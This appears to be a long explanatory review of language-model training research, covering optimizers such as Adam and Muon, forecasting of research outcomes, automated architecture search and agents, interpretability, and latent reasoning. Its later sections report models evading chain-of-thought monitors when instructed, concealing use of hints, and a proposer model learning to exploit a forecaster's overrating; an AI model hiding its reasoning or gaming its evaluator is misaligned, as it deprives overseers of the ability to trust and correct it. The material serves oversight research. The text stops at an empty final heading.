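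Adam's lead over gradient descent is much larger on language than on images, and researchers have proposed several explanations. One is that language produces more extreme noise in the gradients, which Adam handles better. But *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) points out that the gap remains when every step uses the whole dataset, which removes the noise from sampling batches. Another is that large gradients tend to occur where the loss curves sharply, so dividing by the gradient's size gives each weight a suitable step. Researchers observed this pattern in neural networks but did not know why it arises or why it is stronger for language.

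Kunstner and colleagues propose that rare words are the main reason gradient descent does worse than Adam on language models. A few common words make up a large share of any text, but there are so many rare words that together they also make up much of it. They trained a small GPT-2 model and grouped the words by frequency, with about a tenth of the text in each group. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on every group.

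A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each word k has its own weight wₖ with loss ½wₖ², and the total loss weights each word by its frequency πₖ. After t steps of gradient descent,

wₖ(t) = (1 − ηπₖ)ᵗ wₖ(0)

If a common word has a frequency of 0.1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 10 eliminates its error in one step. For a word with a frequency of 0.0001, the same learning rate takes 693 steps to halve the error. Raising the learning rate hardly helps, because above 20 the common word's error grows at every step. Sign descent moves both words' weights equally fast, since the frequency changes the gradient's size but not its sign.

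If rare words cause gradient descent's trouble with text, sufficiently rare classes should cause the same trouble with images. To test this, Kunstner and colleagues added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They made the new images by copying digits and drawing a barcode in the corner, so that half of all the images belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. On ImageNet photographs, the two optimizers performed about equally when classes were equally common, but Adam did better when class frequencies were distributed like word frequencies. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved gradient descent.

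Few explanations of a modification have as much support from direct interventions as the class-imbalance explanation of Adam's lead. Class imbalance also explains part of the curvature pattern, because in a simple linear model with rare classes, gradient size and curvature both became correlated with class frequency during training. Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's lead. They also found that rare classes cause no trouble when the inputs are almost at right angles to each other, so imbalance alone isn't enough.

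The effect of changing the optimizer therefore depends on the data. A researcher who compared Adam with gradient descent only on balanced image datasets would have had little reason to expect a large gain from Adam on text.

### How Muon computes an update

Adam treats every weight separately, but most weights in a transformer belong to matrices. Muon processes the update to each matrix as a whole:

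1. It adds the new gradient to a running total of past gradients, which gives a momentum matrix B.
2. It finds the directions in which B acts. Any matrix can be written as B = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ lists how strongly B acts along each of them (the singular values).
3. It replaces B with UVᵀ. As *MuCon* (2026) explains, this sets every non-zero singular value to 1.
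4. It subtracts the result, multiplied by the learning rate, from the weights.

Suppose the momentum matrix is

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 5.05 | 4.95 |
| Output 2 | 4.95 | 5.05 |

The matrix acts on the direction (1, 1) with strength 10 and on (1, −1) with strength 0.1. Sign descent replaces all four entries with 1, so its update changes nothing along (1, −1). Muon replaces the matrix with one that has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so both directions get an equally strong update.

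Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a Newton–Schulz iteration, which takes a few matrix multiplications. The simplest version repeatedly replaces a scaled matrix X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX, which changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over four rounds, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999.

*Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) notes that the published recipe uses Muon only for the hidden layers and AdamW for the embeddings and output layer. A model trained "with Muon" has usually been trained with both optimizers.

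It is less clear why equal strength should help. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) attributes Muon's advantage to better learning of rare associations, an explanation similar to the rare-word account of Adam. A rare fact may contribute only a weak direction to the gradient, which Muon amplifies. But weak directions can also be noise, which Muon amplifies too. *MuCon* proposes a gentler rule that reduces singular values above a threshold and leaves smaller ones unchanged.

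### How much faster Muon is

Inventors of new optimizers have claimed that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) re-tested these claims after tuning each optimizer separately, including AdamW. Tuning only AdamW's learning rate could double the training speed of a commonly used recipe, which matches the largest speedup claimed for the new optimizers.

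The best optimizers were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW in models below a billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole, including Muon, consistently beat those that treat each weight separately. Three of the matrix-based optimizers ended with similar losses when the models trained on much more text than usual for their size, so Muon's particular way of treating matrices may not matter much.

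Wen and colleagues mainly measured the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss, not the time. They cite evidence that a good implementation keeps the extra computation per step below 10%. An overhead close to that limit would cancel nearly all of the gain at 1.2 billion parameters.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes the decline. It reports a speed-up of nearly 1.4 times over AdamW across models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the learning rate and weight decay are scaled correctly with model size. With incorrect scaling, the speed-up quickly vanishes. It also finds that the best model size for a given compute budget is larger with matrix-based optimizers than with Adam, so a comparison at the best size for Adam may put matrix-based optimizers at a disadvantage.

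The two studies cover nearly the same sizes, so they probably disagree because of how they chose the settings, not because of scale. If the multiplier is 1.1 and keeps falling, Muon would be useless in large models, but if it stays at 1.4, Muon would save almost 30% of the tokens. DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, both use Muon. Their developers evidently expected a benefit, but a single training run at that size can't show how large it was.

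### Growing attention scores in Kimi K2

Muon caused the largest attention scores to keep growing during Kimi K2's training, often at a nearly steady rate. The developers could not have detected this problem from Muon's average speed-up. According to *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, such growth in attention scores can also cause gradient spikes.

QK-norm is the usual remedy for growing scores, but Kimi K2 uses latent attention, where it was hard to apply. The developers added QK-Clip instead. After an update, it checks the largest score S that each head has produced. If S is above 100, it multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by

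√(100/S)

This multiplies the head's scores by 100/S. If the largest score is 400, QK-Clip halves both sets of weights and the score falls to 100. The attention formula doesn't change, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

The fix limits the scores but doesn't explain why they grow. The problem isn't specific to Muon, since Wortsman and colleagues had produced similar growth with AdamW by raising the learning rate. It also doesn't appear in every model. The study of rare associations checked for runaway scores in its models, which had normalization inside attention, and found that these scores could not explain its results. A developer who tested Muon only on such models could easily have missed the problem.

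Large attention scores aren't always dangerous, either. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured them in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released model that works normally. Before further training, its largest score was about 4,800, and 26 to 28 of its heads exceeded Kimi K2's threshold of 100. These were mostly attention-sink heads, whose large scores came from constant terms added to the queries and keys. Further training with Muon changed the largest score by at most 1%, about as little as training with AdamW did, so QK-Clip was unnecessary for this model.

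## How well experts and AI systems predict which change will help

Predicting what a change will do before anyone trains the model is a harder test of understanding than explaining a known result. Several groups have measured how well researchers and language models can do this. The best language models get a fair number of predictions right, but they seem to be much worse at judging architectures than at judging optimizers.

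### Choosing the better of two published methods

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test from AI conference papers for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They paired methods compared in the same paper, because results from different papers may differ for unrelated reasons. For each pair, the test-taker saw a goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and a summary of both methods without their results. The method that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, which left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers.

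The human experts were 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. About two thirds of them had published on their topic. They judged 45 pairs, spending an average of nine minutes on each. The majority vote of the five experts was right for 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic would have raised the score to 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs, which inflates the figure.

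Without extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the full test set, and reasoning models such as o3 did about the same or slightly better. GPT-4.1 reached 77% after fine-tuning on the 6,000 older pairs and with a tool that looked up related papers. On the experts' 45 pairs, it got 29 right (64.4%) and the experts got 22, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

The scoring was stricter for models than for people. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and had to be right both times, so random answers would score only 25%. A model that guesses would score 50% only if it picked the same item in both orders. The untuned models' scores may therefore understate their ability to predict which change will help.

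Wen and colleagues tried to make sure the models hadn't already seen the answers. Every test pair included at least one method published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends, and the look-up tool returned only earlier papers. The researchers also checked 289 possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more mathematical method. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where a shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% where it didn't, so the system may use some shortcuts but doesn't depend on them.

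A model could also score well by recognizing which method a paper was promoting, because a paper's own method usually beats the methods it is compared with, and complete failures rarely appear in papers. The best check on this is a small test with 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which researchers had spent about 100 hours each implementing. The system was right on 21 of the pairs (63.6%), which is encouraging but not clearly better than chance.

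The study provides little evidence about architecture, because Wen and colleagues report no separate accuracy for architectural ideas and the unpublished projects were all about prompting. Only two of the experts' five topics, long context and efficient models, are likely to include many changes to the network itself. The other three were alignment, reasoning and agents.

### Newer models and questions about architecture

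Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, ran a similar test with newer models and 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Under the same strict scoring, GPT-5 got 61.1% and a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters got 77.1%. A version trained to reason before answering got 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs. On leaderboards outside language processing, no model reached 50%. Leaderboards also compare methods across papers, so a method can win because it is newer and used a bigger model. Most of the trained models favoured newer methods on the pairs with the largest gaps.

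In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested predictions about architecture directly, using 500 questions. Each question describes a small artificial dataset and three complete set-ups, including architecture, optimizer and batch size, and the test-taker must predict which set-up will do best. Ren and colleagues trained every set-up with ten seeds and kept only questions with a consistent winner. The leading AI models got about 76% right. Ten machine-learning researchers, who each answered 50 questions, averaged 51%, and the best got 66%.

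Some of these answers are lucky guesses. Ren and colleagues found that with k options, accuracy closely follows

accuracy = a + (1 − a)/k

where a is the share of questions that the test-taker really knows. Solving for a with k = 3 gives:

| Questions | Test-taker | Accuracy | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer only | Leading models | 85–87% | 78–81% |
| Architecture only | Leading models | 58–61% | 37–42% |
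| Architecture only | GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 7% |
| Architecture only | Best researcher | 65% | 48% |

The researcher's 65% probably comes from about 17 questions, so it is weak evidence that people are better than models at judging architectures. The difference between optimizer and architecture questions is much more convincing, because it appears across the leading models on the full benchmark.

The models seem to rely mostly on rules of thumb, such as rejecting a learning rate that is too small. Longer reasoning hardly improved their answers, and a simple statistical model trained on 87 features of similar questions scored 74.2%. They also made little use of information about the dataset. On pairs of questions where only the dataset differed but the winner changed, their accuracy was 46 to 50%, about the same as the 50% a model would get by giving the same answer to both questions.

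AI systems can make better predictions about familiar changes to language-model training. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues (not the Tencent group) trained a 124-million-parameter model 72 times, freezing the word vectors from step 150 onwards in half the runs. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 a description of each run and its loss curve up to a point before the freeze. Both picked the better run in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

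The predicted size is impressive, but the perfect score is less so. The 36 pairs repeat one change at different learning rates, schedules and seeds, so a model could get them all right by always predicting that frozen word vectors do harm. Predicting failures was harder. When the team allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor detected only 41% of the runs that later failed.

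Some of the error in any forecast is unavoidable because the experiments are noisy. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same project. It also repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each to estimate the smallest error a forecaster could achieve. Models have closed about half the gap between this minimum and the error from repeating the previous score. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030 if the current trend continues for four more years.

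Forecasts also become less reliable when a model is trained to make proposals that the forecaster rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Sol predict the gains from proposed changes to architecture, training objective or optimizer. They then trained a smaller model to propose changes with high predicted gains. Early in training, GPT-6 Sol ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 37%, worse than chance, because the smaller model had learned to make the kinds of proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. Lin and colleagues kept accuracy between 61% and 69% by periodically testing some of the top-rated proposals and showing GPT-6 Sol the results.

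### Architecture search

Developers can also skip prediction and try many designs automatically. In architecture search, a developer specifies the allowed designs, for example by listing the operations a layer may use and the ways layers may connect. A program picks candidates, estimates how good each one is, and uses the results to choose the next ones. Training every candidate from scratch takes a lot of computation, so some methods, such as ENAS, let candidates share one set of weights.

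*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared the search method ENAS with picking candidate architectures at random. Random search that stopped training unpromising candidates early did at least as well as ENAS on the Penn Treebank and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Random search did better still when the candidates shared weights, and this version matched or beat every published search method on the Penn Treebank.

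Random search works well if many of the allowed designs are good. If a fraction p of them is good enough, the chance that n random trials include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the designs in a set are good, 60 random trials are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Much of the credit for a successful search then belongs to the people who chose the set, because random search would be hopeless if only one design in a million were good.

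### Agents that propose, run and keep changes

Language-model agents can rewrite a model's code, so they aren't limited to a list of allowed designs. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ASI-ARCH, a system that proposes linear-attention designs, trains them, analyses the results and tries again. They report that 1,773 experiments produced 105 state-of-the-art architectures, or about one in 17. The best one improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as the human-designed Mamba2 did.

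Mamba2's own gain is small. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes a later system, puts it at 0.34 points and also claims nearly three times that gain, so the improvement is about 1 point. If scores were as noisy as in the Tencent re-test, the best of 1,773 equally good designs would score about 0.7 points above their average by luck alone. A 1-point gain therefore needs confirmation with new seeds. It might also depend on the rest of the model, as Gated DeltaNet's lead did in Allen-Zhu's tests with Canon layers.

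Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built a much simpler system called Autoresearch, which mostly improves an existing training recipe. According to kenhuangus, an agent edits a training script of about 630 lines, trains a small language model for five minutes and checks whether the model has become better at predicting text it wasn't trained on. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that one agent tried roughly 700 changes to a 12-layer model in about two days and kept about 20.

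gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* reports that the gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. The changes cut the time to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That is a speed-up of 12%, but an average of only about 0.6% per change. It's still a useful result for two days of unattended work on a model that Karpathy had already tuned.

adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, notes that some gains from one session did not replicate in the next, and quotes Karpathy calling the results "fragile". An agent that tests hundreds of changes on the same held-out text will keep some that suit that text only by chance. Five-minute runs also favour changes that speed up early training, whether or not they help in the long run.

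Transfer to 24 layers is a good sign but a modest test. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* goes somewhat further. Its agents search at about 150 million parameters, and the researchers then scale the best design to 1.3 billion. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy's prediction that swarms of agents will tune small models and move the best ideas to larger ones. But MiniMax's hybrid attention looked good at 28 billion parameters and later proved disappointing, so the last steps of the process Karpathy predicts would remain expensive and uncertain.

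Agents still propose many changes that don't work. In Lin and colleagues' tests on standard language models, 53% of GPT-6 Sol's proposals made the loss worse. The figure for their specially trained model was 39%, down from 70% before training.

Nonetheless, agents are already competitive with human experts at running a series of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave agents and experts the same budget of 40 GPU-hours on eight AI research tasks, with a separate agent writing the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Another model classified 540 of the agents' final submissions, and all of them tuned, combined or modified published methods rather than inventing new ones, as did the human experts' submissions.

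### Whether agents can explain what they find

A search can find useful changes faster than anyone can explain them, because it needs only one number per trial. To explain autoresearch's 20 changes, a researcher could start by removing them one at a time from the final model. Detecting an effect as large as the standard deviation between seeds takes about 16 runs per version, or 336 runs for the final model and the 20 versions with one change removed. Testing all 190 pairs of changes for interactions of the same size would take about 6,750 runs, nearly ten times as many as the search.

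Agents could also run these ablations, which is practical for small models. At five minutes a run, one GPU could finish the 336 runs in 28 hours and the 6,750 in about 23 days. With models the size of those in the Tencent re-test, even the 336 runs would take about 43,000 accelerator-hours.

So far, agents don't seem inclined to run clean ablations unless asked. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. They usually changed one thing at a time. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed and often bundled several training runs into one experiment. But the task was to get the highest score, so this is weak evidence about what agents would do if a developer asked them to explain the score.

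Two other results are more encouraging. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results. Doing so is a good way to test an explanation, although the model's gain in efficiency was too small to distinguish from chance. Ren and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write general rules while answering their questions, and tracked which rules led to correct answers. The much older GPT-4o, given 20 of these rules in its prompt, did almost as well as Claude Opus 5 did without them. Agents can evidently turn the results of many experiments into knowledge that other models can use, at least for new questions of the same kind.

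An ablation measures what a component contributes but doesn't explain how. Santurkar and colleagues could test the usual explanation of why batch normalization works only because they thought to reintroduce the problem it supposedly fixes. None of these benchmarks measures whether agents can come up with experiments like that.

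## Effects on behaviour and oversight that the training loss does not show

An automated search keeps any change that improves its score, so it doesn't account for effects that the score doesn't measure. Some of these effects appear on other benchmarks, as QK-norm's damage to long-text performance did. Others are changes in how a model reaches its answers or in whether people can follow its reasoning, and a developer could miss these even with a full set of benchmark results.

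### Predicting when a copying circuit forms

Researchers have occasionally predicted how a modification would change a model's inner workings. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did so in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which studied a circuit (a group of components that work together) that lets a transformer copy patterns. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again, this circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

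The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The first adds information to each token about the one before it, for example that "Mrs" came before "Dursley". The second, called an induction head, finds tokens that followed the current one earlier in the text and predicts that they will come next.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much better models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, but not in one-layer models, most of this difference appeared suddenly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as induction heads formed. Afterwards the loss was about 0.4 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, so the models gave the right token roughly 1.5 times as much probability.

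The whole change was only a small bump on the training-loss curve, partly because the circuit also causes errors. After it formed, one model did worse on the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage because it predicted "Dursley" again.

To test whether induction heads were responsible, the team changed how attention heads form their keys:

k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the usual key at position j, α is a number the model learns for each head, and the sigmoid function σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is close to 0, the key at "Dursley" is almost the same as the usual key at the "Mrs" before it. A query for "Mrs" then matches "Dursley" directly, so one layer is enough. The team predicted that one-layer models would now make the jump and that deeper models might make it earlier, and both happened. Canon layers give a model a similar shortcut, so they may also make it easier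 for induction heads to form.

The evidence that induction heads improve a model's predictions over the course of a text is much weaker for large models. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing these heads eliminated almost all of the improvement, but Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models. They concluded that induction heads are the minimum a transformer needs for a large improvement, and that bigger models may also use other mechanisms.

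Theorists have since tried to predict when induction heads appear. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the text length, so doubling the length should make it take about four times as long. They used a simplified task and a modified transformer, so this rule may not hold for a full language model.

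### An activation function meant to make neurons readable

Researchers often try to work out what a neuron does by looking at the texts that activate it most. This is hard in language models because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

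Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, also at Anthropic, tried to discourage this with a new activation function for the feed-forward layers:

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

The SoLU activation function multiplies each neuron's activation by its softmax across the layer. If four neurons have activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the outputs are about 3.8, 0, 0 and 0. If all four have an activation of 1, each drops to 0.25. A feature that occupies one neuron therefore keeps most of its activation, while one spread over several neurons shrinks.

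SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it fixed this, keeping the loss within roughly 0.01 of the baseline's in most cases, across models with 1 to 64 layers and up to about 50 billion parameters. The other settings were the same in both versions.

Members of the team then rated 60 random neurons from each of ten models, five with SoLU and five without, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

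The extra LayerNorm also complicates the result. Multiplying every entry of its input by the same number doesn't change its output, and the denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it cancels:

LN(x ⊙ softmax(x)) = LN(x ⊙ eˣ)

Dividing by that denominator shrinks a spread-out feature. This changes the numbers the raters looked at, but not what the next layer receives. The exponential still favours large activations, which may be why some features do end up in single neurons.

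Elhage and colleagues looked for hidden features in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" in descriptions of the body. Many more of its weak activations were unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, but it suggests that SoLU makes some features easier to find and others harder. The researchers also later became more pessimistic about their rating method, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly.

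Two models with nearly the same loss can look very different to someone who inspects them, and the one that looks clearer may not be easier to understand as a whole.

### Reasoning in activations instead of text

A model that writes a chain of thought picks one token at a time, and the vector for that token becomes its next input. A model with latent reasoning skips this choice and uses the final layer's activations as the next input. With x for the prompt, r for written tokens, z for vectors of activations and a for the answer, *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes the two roughly like this:

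Written: x → r₁ → r₂ → … → a

Latent: x → z₁ → z₂ → … → a

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 32,768 bits. This difference is one reason to expect latent reasoning to need fewer steps.

The gains reported so far for latent reasoning are mainly savings in computation. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, accuracy was 25.5% for the version that answered directly, 61.9% with written reasoning and about 56% with either of two latent methods. The latent methods kept more than four fifths of the accuracy gained from written reasoning while using fewer steps. On common-sense questions, answering directly worked best, at 68.3%, followed by the latent methods at 64 to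 66% and written reasoning at 62.9%.

Looped models are a milder variant. They still write tokens but run some of their layers several times before each one, as the Universal Transformer does with its single block. The number of layers that a signal passes through for each token is

depth = fixed layers + loops × repeated layers

The 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and runs them all four times, for a depth of 192.

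Feeding activations back adds more hidden depth than looping does, because the depth accumulates from one step to the next, while looping keeps the depth per token fixed. A 16-layer model that feeds its activations back six times can pass a result through 7 × 16 = 112 layers before it writes anything, and every further step adds another 16.

### The argument about oversight

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations argue in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), that latent reasoning could make models harder to oversee. In a transformer, information can move up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but a result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes it down. They conclude that long chains of reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, must pass through the text.

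People can usually read a model's chain of thought because models learn to write from human language. Developers can therefore run a monitor, an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour. If the most serious kinds of misbehaviour require long reasoning, some of that reasoning should be visible. With latent reasoning, the model can send intermediate results back to the first layer without writing them down.

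The claim about information flow follows from the architecture, but the claim about readability is empirical and could become false even if the architecture stays the same. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that training can make the text less like ordinary language, that a chain of thought may leave out incriminating reasoning, and that some harmful actions need little reasoning. They recommend that developers consider whether to use an architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor, and explain their decision publicly if they deploy it. This recommendation is much weaker than the bans on latent reasoning that others have proposed.

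It is harder to decide which architectures hide enough reasoning to warrant special concern. Raschka points out that reusing layers adds computation before the next token, just as adding ordinary layers or using a larger model would. This is a good objection to treating every looped model as a special danger, but it is weaker for models that feed activations back, because a larger model still has a fixed depth per token. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* avoids the need for a sharp line by measuring how much serial computation a model can do without writing anything down. Redwood wants companies to disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow.

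*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calls it an open question whether leading developers will adopt latent reasoning, and suggests that moving a model away from the natural-language reasoning it learns in pretraining would take a lot of training.

### What developers told METR

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, METR asked the companies whether their models could think in "neuralese" instead of English. All four said that they did not use such architectures.

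METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from the companies' architecture information that none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without a chain of thought. METR also tested performance without written reasoning on four benchmarks, so it did not rely only on what the companies said.

The process still depended on the companies' cooperation. They could withdraw without explanation before approving the release of any non-public information, and they could redact what METR published about them. Planned Obsolescence adds that METR could ask about specific concerns but could not make open-ended requests, such as for a detailed description of a company's training process. Asking about neuralese would not reveal an architectural risk that nobody has thought of yet.

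The answers also went out of date quickly. Around the start of September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, uses a looped architecture. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues responded that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that The Information compared the design to Geiping and colleagues' model, which repeats a group of middle layers. These reports don't contradict what OpenAI told METR about its models six months earlier. A model with only a few loops might fit METR's description, since looping adds a limited amount of hidden computation per token.

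Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, as saying that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors when instructed to, but found no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside unrelated text. In OpenAI's tests, Astra violated safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

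Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these results whether looping contributed to the decline. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) gives greater capability as the other proposed explanation, because more capable models may need less text to solve a problem. Wang and another group had already found that more capable models tend to be less monitorable.

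### Experiments that vary the architecture

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested the effect of looping by running Ouro models with four, six or eight loops, keeping the weights and questions the same. They added a hint to each question. In five of their eight tasks, the hint was a user's correct guess at the answer, and in the other three it was a condition that the model should take into account. A monitor checked the chain of thought for a statement that the model had used the hint.

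A model may also solve a question without help, so the monitor shouldn't have to flag every correct answer. With p₀ for the accuracy without the hint and p₁ for the accuracy with it, at least a share R of the correct answers must be due to the hint:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The monitorability score is the share of correct answers that the monitor flags, divided by R and capped at 1. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, R is 0.5, and a monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers gets a score of 0.6.

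More loops lowered the score on three tasks, but only when the prompt told the model to hide its use of the hint. The hint in all three was a user's guess. With eight loops instead of four, the smaller Ouro model's score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic puzzles, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The score hardly changed on the other five tasks. Neither the length of the chain of thought nor the change in accuracy explained the pattern.

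This is some evidence that extra hidden computation can reduce monitorability, but there are other possible explanations. Ouro normally uses four loops, so a model that runs eight may behave differently just because the setting is unusual. Wang and colleagues noticed that with more loops the models more often treated the guess as a check on their own work. If the models did rely on the guess less, part of the drop would be accurate reporting instead of concealment. Dividing by R should correct for this, but the correction is rough with only four runs per question.

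Ferreira and colleagues held the base model fixed and varied the form of reasoning. They trained every version to exploit hints, then tested how well several monitors could detect when a hint had changed the answer. Detection depended less on the form of reasoning than on the task and the monitor's access to the model. In mathematics, reading the written reasoning worked well because a copied answer often didn't match the calculation before it. The text helped less on common-sense questions because many arguments can support the same answer. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, was the most reliable monitor overall and also worked for latent reasoning.

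Probes could therefore replace some of what developers lose when models no longer reason in text. But the researchers trained this probe on examples where they knew whether the hint had changed the answer. A developer looking for an unknown kind of misbehaviour would have no such examples. The models were also small, and their latent reasoning was short.

The same study contains a result about behaviour that Ferreira, Aziz and Titov treated mainly as an obstacle. Before the special training, they added a sentence in which the user suggests the correct answer. It changed accuracy by the following number of points:

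| Form of reasoning | Mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | +22.0 | +6.7 |
| Written | −3.2 | +23.5 |
| Latent (CODI) | −24.8 | +1.0 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | −26.6 | +2.0 |

On common-sense questions, the latent models mostly ignored the suggestion, while the model with written reasoning often followed it. In mathematics, suggesting the correct answer cut the latent models' accuracy by almost half. A developer who looked only at accuracy on ordinary questions would not have expected either effect. However, the latent mathematics models came from other research groups, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

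### Whether interpretability tools still work

If people can't read a model's reasoning, they need tools that interpret its activations, and an architectural change can also affect how much they can trust those tools. Earlier studies had found patterns in latent reasoning that looked like a search through several possible solutions. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compared latent-reasoning models with models trained on the same curriculum that did not feed activations back. Similar patterns appeared in the models without this feedback, and even in untrained ones. A researcher who finds such a pattern therefore can't conclude from it that the model is searching through solutions.

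*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) is more optimistic. It reports that latent vectors contain meaningful reasoning steps, and that shifting the vectors in directions found by probes improved reasoning in models of up to 8 billion parameters without changing any weights. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If changing a vector leads to better answers, that is evidence that the vector matters, whereas finding a pattern that also appears in an untrained model is not. But better answers don't prove that the researchers have correctly identified what the vector represents.

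### Why there are so few controlled comparisons

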